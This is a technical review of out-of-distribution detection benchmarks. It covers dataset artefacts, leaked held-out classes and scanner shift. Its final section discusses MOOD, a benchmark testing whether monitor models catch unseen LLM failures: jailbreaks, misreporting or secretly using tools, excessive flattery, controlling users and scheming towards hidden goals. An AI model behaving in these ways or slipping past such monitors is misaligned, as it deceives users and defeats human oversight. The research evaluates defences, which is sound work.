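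Most of the detectors without class names were close to chance. CLIPN did well on cars and food, probably because many captions in its pretraining data name them, but not on expressions. The softmax score was better than the other unlabelled methods, but its miss rate at the usual threshold was between 81% and 89%. Class names helped, but they didn't produce a reliable detector.

The failure also depends on the dataset. The method that matches altered pictures gave decent results on the same kind of test with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike, and strong results on far-OOD sets. Yang and colleagues accept detectors without class names where similar-looking unknowns are unlikely or missing them does little harm. For example, a system that only has to notice that a patient is ill can safely treat a new disease as a familiar one.

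An experiment by Du and colleagues also suggests that class information matters. When they gave the wild images random labels instead of the classifier's predictions, SAL's average miss rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 57.4%.

Testing a detector still does not require task annotation. Label blindness concerns the information a detector learns from, whereas a test only compares the detector's flags with membership labels. Yang and colleagues exposed the failures using only those labels, which they derived from the class names already in the datasets. For new deployment data, though, someone has to decide whether each sampled input belongs to a known class. With three quarters of the car models as ID, the annotator only has to answer yes or no to whether a photograph shows one of 147 models, but has to know the cars to do so.

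## ImageNet and medical scans: detecting a change of source instead of new content

In the tests with car models and facial expressions, the known and unknown classes came from the same dataset. Many OOD tests instead take the ID images from one collection and the OOD images from another. The two collections then differ not only in content but also in resolution, compression and framing. A detector can reach a high AUROC by picking up these other differences alone, even if it can't recognise a new kind of object. Checking the provenance labels won't reveal the problem, because they may all be correct.

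### A resizing fault in two popular test sets

Liang and colleagues released resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet along with ODIN, and these became popular OOD sets for CIFAR detectors. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in the pictures. To show how easy this made the test, they wrote a score that needs no neural network:

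$$\text{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in N}(x_i-x_j)^2,\qquad s(x)=\Big|\,\text{TV}(x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{TV}(x_m)\Big|$$

Here $N$ is the set of all pairs of neighbouring pixels and $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the training images. The total variation TV is larger for rough or noisy images than for smooth ones, so the score is high for any image much rougher or smoother than the average training image.

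They then remade both sets with a correct resizing operation. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. CSI, their own detector, and the rotation detector were both trained here without class labels. The rotation detector learns to predict how far a picture has been turned.

| OOD set | Smoothness only | Rotation detector | CSI | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original | 0.957 | 0.892 | 0.975 | 0.907 |
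| LSUN, corrected | 0.441 | 0.777 | 0.903 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet, original | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.976 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 0.528 | 0.832 | 0.933 | 0.874 |

Counting pixel differences worked better than a trained classifier's softmax score on the original LSUN set, but was slightly worse than guessing on the corrected set. The fault also changed which detector looked better, since the rotation detector beat the softmax score on the original ImageNet pictures but lost to it on the corrected ones.

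Some of the change in the ImageNet rows may come from different content. The original pictures came from TinyImageNet, whereas Tack and colleagues drew the new ones from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, leaving out four classes that overlapped with CIFAR-10. The LSUN rows give a cleaner comparison, because both versions show scenes from the same collection.

Two collections can still differ when both are processed correctly. The smoothness score also reached 0.859 on house numbers, for which nobody had reported a fault, probably because close-up photographs of digits have a different texture from photographs of animals and vehicles. It reached only 0.521 on CIFAR-100, whose pictures have the same format as CIFAR-10's. A tester can run this score in minutes on any proposed OOD set. A high result suggests that the set is easy to detect for the wrong reason, but a low one rules out only this shortcut.

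### ImageNet-OOD: new classes from the same collection

A more thorough remedy is to take the OOD images from the same source as the ID images. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K belong to a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, with about 21,000 classes. The same team gathered both in the same way. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) used the larger collection to build a test set with new classes and as little covariate shift as possible.

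Earlier researchers had done this too, but a class that isn't on the list of 1,000 can still contain known objects. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a tree of concepts in which broad categories branch into narrower ones. Yang and colleagues used the tree to remove doubtful classes, then checked the rest by eye:

1. Remove the 1,000 known classes and every category above or below them in the tree. A class of frozen desserts, for example, may contain pictures of ice cream, which is a known class.
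2. Remove all living things, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. It doesn't place "herbivore" above "cattle", so the previous step would leave herbivores in.
3. Remove classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as unusual examples of a known category. If a network has learned only dogs and vehicles, it may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then just an unfamiliar animal.
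4. Compare the remaining classes with neighbouring known classes and drop those that people can't tell apart. Violas and violins look the same in most photographs, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver.
5. Look through the selected images for labelling mistakes.

Removing the known classes, their relatives and the living things left 5,074 candidate classes. Checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so the researchers compared only close neighbours in the tree. Choosing the classes took 20 hours and the final review took six, yielding 31,807 images in 637 classes. The work averaged only about three seconds per image because most decisions covered a whole class at once.

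The drawback was a narrower test. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals, but the OOD set contains no unknown animals or plants, so it can't test whether a detector would notice an unfamiliar breed of dog.

The next table compares AUROCs, averaged over 13 networks, on ImageNet-OOD and OpenImage-O, another hand-selected set whose pictures come from a different collection. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the feature vector departs from the main directions of the training features. ASH deletes the weaker parts of the feature vector.

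| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Largest cosine similarity to a class | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 |

ASH, the best detector on OpenImage-O, beat the softmax score by 5.5 points there but was slightly worse than softmax on ImageNet-OOD, where the best detector gained only 0.9 points. Even the small gain from using the largest logit is doubtful, because it separated new classes from correctly classified ID images no better than softmax did (0.863 against 0.869). Its advantage came from accepting more of the ID images that the classifier had got wrong.

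OpenImage-O also differs from ImageNet-OOD in content, so the lost advantage doesn't prove that the detectors were responding to the source. Two other experiments test this more directly.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes, with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of known classes. They divided each set into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a network trained on an unrelated collection, and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC. For the energy score, which adds up the exponentials of all the logits, the line started at about 0.86 for the renditions and 0.77 for the new classes. The energy score was therefore better at detecting known objects in an unfamiliar style than unfamiliar objects. ViM showed the same pattern, but for the softmax score the difference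 between the two lines was within the margin of error.

The other experiment used untrained networks with random weights. Nothing is in-distribution for such a network, so a detector built on it should have an AUROC near 0.5 on any pair of sets. The detectors scored near 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored blurred ImageNet pictures as unusual and noisy ones as more familiar than the originals. These responses can't reflect anything learned about the known classes. Like the smoothness score, this check needs no extra labels, and a tester could apply it to any image benchmark.

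### Fi-ImageNet-1k: unknown objects inside the ID data

ImageNet-OOD still uses images from outside ImageNet-1K. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set. Some of the set's 50,000 photographs are mislabelled, and some of those show an object that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish.

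The candidates came from ReImageNet, a 2026 project in which experts relabelled the whole validation set. The experts left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". For each of these images, the new annotators had the original label, a description written by a multimodal language model and the results of a reverse image search. They also had two lists of classes to rule out: the known classes that a vision model ranked closest to the picture, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label.

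The work had three stages:

1. Two annotators who knew all 1,000 classes judged every image independently. They could call it OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, they had to name the object and find no known object anywhere in the picture.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them and all three reviewed the image together. Without full agreement, it counted as ambiguous.

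| Earlier mark | Images | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet-1k class" | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "Uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

The first row shows that yes-or-no labels can be unreliable near the boundary. Experts had labeled these 474 images as outside ImageNet, but 42% of them contained a known object.

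Each usable image also took many judgements. Two annotators each judged 2,597 images, giving 5,194 verdicts, or about eight for every image admitted, before any joint review. Assuming two to five minutes per verdict, the first stage alone takes 16 to 40 minutes per admitted image. That is hundreds of times the three seconds for ImageNet-OOD, and the upper end is close to half the time Cityscapes needed to label every pixel of a street scene. Deciding a membership label near the boundary can take as much expertise as a detailed annotation, even though the label is only a single bit.

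### Current results, and what makes the images hard

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with 21 detectors. The table shows results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, using the detector with the lowest miss rate on each test set. NINCO is another set whose makers checked every image for known objects. IN1k-OOD was the hardest of the older sets for EVA02-L.

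| OOD set | Images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

Of the eight classifiers, DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, had the best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k, at 64.4%. All these figures are slightly optimistic because the best of 21 detectors was picked using the test results.

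Vision-language models can classify a photograph without any training on ImageNet, by measuring how well it matches the text of each class name. Using only the 1,000 known names, the best of eight such models missed 71.8%. The detectors improved when the researchers added names of things outside ImageNet and scored each image by the known names' share of the total match:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c}a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c}a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m}a(x,n_m)}$$

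Here $t_c$ are the known names, $n_m$ are the added ones, and $a$ grows exponentially with the similarity between image and text. A low share means that the picture looks more like something outside ImageNet. These are the miss rates for SigLIP2-g, the model that did best with added names:

| Added names | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet, chosen to be far from the known classes | 68.9% |
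| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, written by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the objects in the test set | 6.0% |

The last row isn't a usable detector, because nobody knows in advance what the unknown objects will be. It does show that the model can distinguish a Denison barb from an electric ray when given the right word. The choice of words also affects the results, much as the choice of tuning outliers does. On a set of plant photographs, the distant words gave an average miss rate of 1.2% over the eight models, while the close relatives gave 40.4%. The figures for Fi-ImageNet-1k may slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers used results on that same set to decide how many names to add.

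The set has only 655 images, so a miss rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. That is too wide to separate EVA02-L from DINOv3-7B but far narrower than the gap between this set and the others. The images show 522 different kinds of object, so they don't repeat one another as frames from a single drive do.

The selection effect is more serious. Each picture entered ImageNet because the people who checked it had accepted a wrong label, so the set consists of objects that had already fooled someone. Rozumnyi and colleagues see this as a strength because it guarantees difficult images. But it also means that the 65% figure doesn't predict the result for the unknown objects a deployed classifier would typically meet. On the other hand, the annotators excluded the 980 images they couldn't agree on, which may include some of the hardest.

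Close resemblance to a known class only partly explains why these images are hard to detect. The annotators marked 358 of them as showing a near relative of the class in their original label, such as a different breed or a sister species. Using a softmax score over the known class names, the eight vision-language models missed an average of 83.1% of these 358 images and 75.6% of the other 297. With the same score, they missed an average of 65.7% of the images in ImageNet-OOD and 60.9% of those in NINCO.

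One possible reason is that the classifiers learned from the same kind of mistake. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set. If ImageNet's 1.28 million training images have a similar error rate, about 17,000 of them show unknown objects under known names, and training on them in effect teaches a network to accept such objects. This can't be the whole explanation, because the vision-language models weren't trained on ImageNet labels and did no better with the known names alone.

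Fi-ImageNet-1k has an advantage over most OOD sets because its images come from a definite population, the unknown objects that remain after a web search for 1,000 names and a human check. A miss rate of about 65% is a fair estimate for someone who collects images that way and wants a detector to catch the remaining mistakes.

### Should a new scanner count as out-of-distribution?

ImageNet-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k keep the source nearly constant so that only the content changes. In hospitals, the diseases often stay the same but a new scanner produces images with different contrast or resolution. Testers have three ways to label such images.

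Hsu and colleagues counted covariate-shifted images as OOD, whereas *OpenOOD v1.5* counts them as ID, a rule its developers call full-spectrum evaluation. A third approach counts an image as ID only if the classifier labels it correctly, so some covariate-shifted images can count as ID and others as OOD.

The same result can count as a success or a failure, depending on whether the tester labels scans from a new machine as OOD or ID. If a detector flags 70% of these scans, its detection rate is 70% under the first label and its false alarm rate is 70% under the second.

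*OpenOOD v1.5* reports that detectors do much worse under the full-spectrum rule. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, with the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R as the ID set and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.480 for the softmax score and 0.359 for ViM. Both are below 0.5, which means that the detectors more often than not rated a painting or cartoon of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one.

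These figures also allow a calculation for mixed ID data. AUROC is an average over ID images, so if half of them are ordinary photographs and half are renditions, the result is the average of the two AUROCs:

| Detector | Photographs only | Renditions only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.579 |

The two detectors score the same on ordinary photographs but differ by six points on the mixture. A benchmark that leaves out covariate-shifted ID images can't show this difference.

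The false alarms also include images that the classifier labels correctly. With the threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score flagged 18% of correctly classified photographs and 42% of correctly classified renditions. ViM flagged 22% of the photographs and 69% of the renditions.

*OpenMIBOOD*, the medical benchmark, also has a category for covariate-shifted ID images, separate from its near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that detectors based on feature vectors lead on this benchmark. They contrast this with another medical study, in which no score beat the softmax score across all sources of failure. The ImageNet results are also a reason for caution, because ViM and the Mahalanobis distance, which both use feature vectors,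 were among the detectors most easily disturbed by a change of appearance. Before relying on the ranking, a hospital would want to know how often these detectors raise false alarms on scans of familiar conditions from an unfamiliar machine.

The full-spectrum answer seems the better default for a new scanner. Medical image files normally record which machine produced them, so software can identify an unfamiliar scanner without a detector, and engineers can then check the classifier on its images. A detector that mainly recognises scanners would add little to this check, and it would flag so many images that the few important flags would be easy to miss. Counting the change as OOD makes more sense when nothing records it, as with a failing part or a wrong setting, and when it makes the classifier unreliable.

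A tester can find out what a detector responds to by varying the source and the content separately. Here are invented flagged shares for such a test:

| | Familiar scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions | 5% | 70% |
| New condition | 8% | 72% |

A test that compared only known conditions on the familiar scanner with the new condition on the new scanner would give a detection rate of 72% at a 5% false alarm rate. The full table shows that the detector barely responds to the condition itself, which raises the flagged share by only two or three percentage points on either scanner. But the full table is harder to fill in. The file already records the scanner's name, whereas someone has to establish which patients have the new condition, and few of them may have been scanned on the familiar scanner.

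### The same confound in time

Recordings have a similar problem, because a detector can respond to how much time has passed instead of to the anomaly. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a trained network. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault such as a stuck engine begins at step 166. The simplest test labels the steps before the fault as normal and those after it as anomalous. But a lander near the ground moves differently from one high above it, so a detector whose score rises towards the end of every run will look good even if it can't detect faults.

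The benchmark checks for this by scoring fault-free runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. A detector that responds only to faults should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these runs. Lyapunov divergence, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart, reached 0.812. Five of the other seven detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

For the main results, the benchmark therefore matches each run with a fault to a clean run with the same random seed and compares the two only at the same time steps. Under this comparison, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance. The best detector predicts the lander's next state from its current state and action and flags large errors. Its average AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

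Subtracting the false signal from the raw AUROC is simpler, and the benchmark reports such a figure as a diagnostic, but it can underrate a good detector. For the best detector, it would give less than 0.80, well below the matched result. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the effects of time and of the fault don't simply add up, and subtraction can take off too much for a trend that made little difference to the detector's ranking.

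Matching runs by time does not fully isolate the fault. After an engine sticks, the faulty lander may still be in the air at a step when the clean one has already landed, so a detector can tell the runs apart by position without recognising the engine fault. The benchmark includes such consequences on purpose, because a real fault would have them too. When testers add a sensor fault to a finished recording, the underlying flight is identical in both runs, so the comparison isolates the fault much better.

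## Document classification: a trained class used as the unknown one

The tests with car models and facial expressions were class-split tests, in which the model learns some classes of a labelled dataset and the tester uses the rest as OOD data. Such tests need no new labels and largely avoid differences in source between the known and OOD data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this setup as usual in open-set recognition, a closely related field, whereas OOD benchmarks usually pair different datasets.

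The test is valid only if the held-out class is absent from both the model's training data and the data used to fit the detector. For a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, for example, the latter is the data used to compute the mean and covariance.

### Splitting a document collection by class

Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Out of distribution detection with attention head masking for multimodal document classification*. They used Tobacco3482, a set of scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits in ten classes, such as memo, letter and résumé. They trained LayoutLMv3, a network that uses a page's text, layout and image, on nine classes and held out the advertisements. The Mahalanobis score missed 15.5% of the advertisements. They also tested Tobacco3482 against a set of financial documents, with each in turn as the ID set. The miss rate was 1% in one direction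 and 54% in the other.

A class split doesn't remove every shortcut. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a larger set of 400,000 pages from the same archive, in 16 classes. Identification codes from the litigation appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier that used only features of these codes was right 69% of the time. A detector might therefore recognise a held-out class by its codes.

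Deleting a class by its label can also miss some of its pages. Larson and Leach estimate that 10.5% of the labels are wrong, rising to 31.3% for pages labelled "letter". If a tester holds out every page with that label, letters labelled as something else stay in the training data, and some of the held-out pages in the OOD set may belong to known classes. Tobacco3482 may have a different error rate.

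The network may also have seen the class during pre-training, since document networks often pre-train on IIT-CDIP, the archive from which both collections come. In *A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Gu, Ming and colleagues (2023) held out four RVL-CDIP classes and defined OOD relative to the final training data, because pre-training data is hard to characterise. In one experiment, they also used a classifier to find and remove pages of the held-out classes from the archive before pre-training two networks. A tester needs this extra step to claim that a network has never seen a memo, but deleting memos from the final training data is enough to claim that it never learned "memo" as a class.

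### A detector that did worse than chance

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes what happens when a tester skips even that deletion. The detector it studies switches off 25 different sets of LayoutLMv3's attention heads, the components that relate parts of a page to one another, and records how the network's representation of the page changes. This gives 77 numbers per page, and a Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual they are.

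Balachandran used memos as the unknown class because they resemble other office documents. But the network had trained on memos, and the data for fitting the detector also included them. The average AUROC over five runs was 0.326. Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detectors.

| Detector | Memos left in | Memos deleted, network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switching off heads | 0.326 | 0.911 |
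| Mahalanobis distance on feature vectors | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Distance to nearest training pages | 0.634 | 0.924 |

A quicker check gave a similar result. Balachandran kept the original network and the same fitted detector but replaced the memos with advertisements, which had never been in the training data. The first detector's AUROC rose to 0.936.

The faulty split came from Balachandran's own earlier audit of the head-masking method. Constantinou and colleagues, who developed the method, had held out their unknown class correctly. The preprint therefore documents one case of the mistake and doesn't establish how common it is.

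### Why a leak can reverse the score

According to Balachandran, memos lie well inside the cluster of familiar pages, so the detector correctly rates them as familiar and the test counts this as an error. That accounts for a poor result, but an AUROC below 0.5 requires memos to look more familiar than the other known pages. If they looked equally familiar, the AUROC would be 0.5.

When a tester labels one of the trained classes as OOD, some classes will nearly always look less unusual than the rest. Suppose a detector is fitted to three equally large classes, whose items lie 1, 2 and 3 units from the centre of the data, and scores items by that distance. If the tester labels the closest class as OOD, every OOD item looks less unusual than every ID item, and the AUROC is 0. The AUROC is 0.5 with the middle class and 1 with the farthest, so the average over the three classes is 0.5.

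The same average holds for any detector and any number $K$ of equally large classes. In a leaked test the detector stays the same whichever class the tester picks, so each pair of classes enters the average once in each direction:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\text{AUROC}(c)=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{c<c'}\big[P(s_c>s_{c'})+P(s_{c'}>s_c)\big]=\frac{1}{2}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of a random item from class $c$, and ties count as half. Unless every class has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, some must fall below it. Balachandran's later experiments with deliberate leaks fit this well. In 20 leaked settings, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score ranged from 0.25 to 0.76 and averaged 0.50.

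Memos may have scored low partly because they are the largest class in Tobacco3482, with 619 pages, and so shift the centre towards themselves. The detector also matters, since AUROC fell below 0.5 in only two of the five runs with the ordinary Mahalanobis score and in one with the nearest-neighbour score. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out a leak.

### A test for leaked classes

Balachandran proposes detecting leaks by comparing the detectors with a supervised reader, a linear classifier trained on examples labelled ID and OOD. The reader can't serve as a detector because it needs examples of the unknown class, but it shows whether the network's features contain enough information to separate that class. If the network was trained on memos, it has learned to tell them from other pages, so the reader should be almost perfect while the detectors do badly. On the leaked memos, the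 reader's AUROC was 1.000 in all five runs.

A new class that is hard for detectors may also be harder for the reader. When Balachandran trained a text classifier without a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on that newsgroup, and the reader scored 0.88.

The rule flags a split when the reader's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors scores below 0.65. Balachandran tested it on two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100.

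| Setting | Number | AUROC of the better detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown class left in the fitting data | 20 | 0.25–0.78 | 18 |
| Same class removed from the fitting data, network unchanged | 20 | 0.81–1.00 | 0 |
| Unknown images from another dataset | 12 | 0.64–1.00 | 1 |

The rule caught 18 of 20 leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean settings. Both misses involved cats, which the detectors rated as fairly unusual even when the fitting data included them. The false alarm came from the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, a difficult pair because the two datasets cover similar subjects.

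These results are a weak test of the reader, because its AUROC was at least 0.94 in all 52 settings. Flagging every split in which the better detector scored below 0.65 would have given the same 18 and 31. The main evidence that the reader helps is the Mac newsgroup, which the detectors' scores alone would have flagged wrongly.

The comparison between the first two rows is more convincing. Removing the class from the fitting data raised the better detector's AUROC in all 20 pairs, including those with cats, even though the network stayed the same. But a tester who can refit the detector without a class can also check the fitting data for that class, which is simpler than any statistical test.

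The rule also often missed the leak that inspired it. Balachandran recommends applying it to the network's ordinary feature vectors, but on those it flagged the leaked memos in only two of five runs. It was more sensitive when applied to the 77 numbers from switching off heads. In a small trial with CIFAR-10, however, that version also wrongly flagged three of five settings in which the class was no longer in the fitting data.

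Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 pairs of standard image datasets. It flagged only the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair, which had also caused the earlier false alarm. Twelve of the 24 pairs had already appeared among the clean settings, so the audit adds less evidence than 24 new pairs would. The OOD images in every pair came from a different dataset, so none could have been in the fitting data and the audit could measure only false alarms.

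The rule also passed the pairing of CIFAR-10 with STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes, so most of the supposed unknowns show known kinds of object. The rule checks for a class in the fitting data and isn't designed to find ID objects in the OOD images.

### When the unknown class overlaps the known ones

A class-split test can give a reversed score even if the held-out class is absent from all training and fitting data. In *Testing the Test* (2026), Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues held out each class in turn from three ten-class image sets and fitted three standard detectors to the remaining nine. The detectors worked on either raw pixels or codes from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without class labels.

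To measure how far the classes overlap, Ascárate and colleagues find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image and count how many belong to a different class. If $d_i$ is this count for image $i$, the overlap index for $m$ images is the average share of such neighbours:

$$L_k=\frac{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_m}{m\,k}$$

An index of zero means that every image has neighbours only from its own class. With ten equally large classes, complete mixing would give an index of about 0.9. The last column gives the share of tests with an AUROC below 0.5, averaged over the three detectors.

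| Image set | Detector works on | Overlap index | AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | codes | 0.84 | 50% |

When classes overlap, images from the held-out class can lie in a dense region of known images, while unusual examples of the known classes lie further out. Reversing the score would fix the result for some held-out classes and worsen it for others. Users can't choose the right direction in advance because they don't know which kind of unknown will arrive.

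The index clearly separates Fashion-MNIST from the two photograph collections, but that is only three datasets. It also doesn't explain why reversals within Fashion-MNIST were much more common with codes than with pixels, even though the index was slightly lower for codes. Classes are far more mixed in pixels than they usually are in a trained classifier's features, so these reversal rates probably don't apply to document networks like LayoutLMv3.

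Balachandran tried a version of the overlap index on the 52 settings described earlier. It separated leaked from clean settings with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.995 for a score based on the proposed rule. The index had little chance of passing this test because it depends on where the images lie, not on which images the tester used to fit the detector, and only the fitting data differed between the 20 leaks and their 20 matched controls. Balachandran accepts that the two methods diagnose different faults and recommends using both.

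Removing a leaked class from the training data and retraining can fix the test. If the class was already absent and the score is still reversed, the tester needs features that separate the classes better, or has to accept that the detector can't recognise that class as unknown.

### What replication would need, and what retraining costs

The 52 settings provide narrower evidence for the leak diagnostic than 52 independent tests would, because they all reuse the same four networks. Many also share fitting data, and the three repetitions changed only how Balachandran divided the data for the supervised reader. Balachandran gives 95% intervals of 70% to 97% for the share of leaks caught and 84% to 99% for the share of clean settings passed, but says they apply only within this design.

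A replication by another team would need many separately trained networks, with only a few settings for each, and larger datasets such as ImageNet. It would also need more classes that are clean but difficult, deleted before training the network and not just before fitting the detector. Only four of the clean image settings paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, and one of those produced the false alarm. Ideally, the people who apply the rule wouldn't know which splits contain a leak.

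Leave-class-out retraining, the correct protocol, requires training a new network for every held-out class and every repeat. Balachandran trained 20 LayoutLMv3 networks, for four document classes with five runs each, and 15 text networks for three newsgroups. Holding out each of the ten Tobacco3482 classes in turn, with five runs each, would require 50 networks.

The computing required is moderate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Attention Head Masking for Multimodal Document Classification*, an earlier version of their paper, Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues (2024) report 72 hours on one A100 graphics processor for four document tests with LayoutLMv3. If each test involved five training runs, that is at most 3.6 hours per network, including the search for which attention heads to switch off. At that rate, 50 networks would take no more than 180 processor hours and no new annotation.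 Removing the classes from the pre-training data as well would take far more computing, because Gu and colleagues' full pre-training set contains around 11 million items.

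## Monitors for language models: keeping failures out of the training data

A tester can delete memos from a small document collection and retrain the network, but nobody can do the same for a modern language model. Its developer has trained it on much of the public web and then on large sets of safety examples, so an outsider can rarely show that a given kind of conversation is OOD for it. A new kind of failure doesn't stay new for long either, because developers may add published examples to the next model's training data. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, but it is hard to find test examples that certainly qualify. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that even very large models are limited by their training data and can make confident mistakes on rare cases.

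This is a particular problem for testing monitors, which read a language model's conversations and flag unsafe behaviour. A common type is the guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether guard models catch kinds of failure that were missing from their training data, and whether adding an OOD detector helps. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), they fixed a training set that excluded chosen failure types and trained their own monitors on it, rather than searching for failures absent from existing monitors' training data.

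### A restricted training set and seven unseen failures

The training set contains 533,620 general examples of following instructions and 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. To make the conversations, Feng and colleagues took prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had a language model write replies with a chosen level of harmful intent, and had a second model score how harmful each reply actually was.

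The test conversations have two labels each, one for familiarity and one for safety:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2,160 | 784 |
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 10,235, in seven sets |

Four of the seven failure sets have unusual prompts. One contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Two involve deception about software tools. The assistant misreports what a tool did in one and secretly uses a tool in the other. The fourth contains insecure code. The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies, in which the assistant flatters the user excessively, tries to control them, or schemes towards a hidden goal.

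### Auditing for leaks with a language model as judge

If one of these failure types had stayed in the training data, the test would have had the same fault as the one with the leaked memos. Feng and colleagues therefore wrote a description of each type and had a language model judge whether sampled conversations matched it. In each failure set, between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations matched their own description. In the safety-labelled training data, the match rate ranged from 0.3% for extreme flattery to 7.8% for controlling replies. In the general training data, it was at most 4.0%.

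If the 7.8% is right, about 6,600 training conversations show the supposedly unseen controlling behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge. This is plausible, but the three mistakes they print are all test conversations that the judge rejected, so they don't show whether it wrongly accepted training conversations. The match rate can't settle the question either:

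$$m=\ell\,s+(1-\ell)\,f$$

Here $m$ is the share of training conversations that match, $\ell$ is the share that really show the failure, $s$ is the share of real cases the judge recognises, and $f$ is the share of other conversations it wrongly matches. With $m$ at 7.8% and $s$ at 92.8%, the true leak $\ell$ could be anything from zero to 8.4%, depending on $f$. A person who read a few hundred of the matches could narrow this range considerably.

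Some matches may be correct without being leaks. The description of a jailbreak covers any request that explicitly sets the task in a make-believe situation, so a harmless request for a story could match it.

Two of the three printed examples also look like errors in the test set rather than in the judge's verdict. One, from the flattery set, is a plain reply about a recipe and contains no flattery. The other, from the jailbreak set, gives sensible advice about a refund. A flawless monitor would accept both, and the test would count both as misses.

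### A threshold set by 22 conversations

Each monitor gives a conversation $x$ a score $S(x)$. Feng and colleagues set the threshold $t$ so that the monitor flags 1% of the familiar safe conversations, and then measure recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flags:

$$P_{\text{safe}}\big(S(x)>t\big)=0.01,\qquad \text{recall}=P_{\text{unsafe}}\big(S(x)>t\big)$$

Recall is one minus the miss rate.

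With 2,160 safe conversations, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate depends on the 22 or so that score highest. The Wilson interval for 22 out of 2,160 runs from 0.7% to 1.5%, so the true false alarm rate could be about 1.5 times the intended rate.

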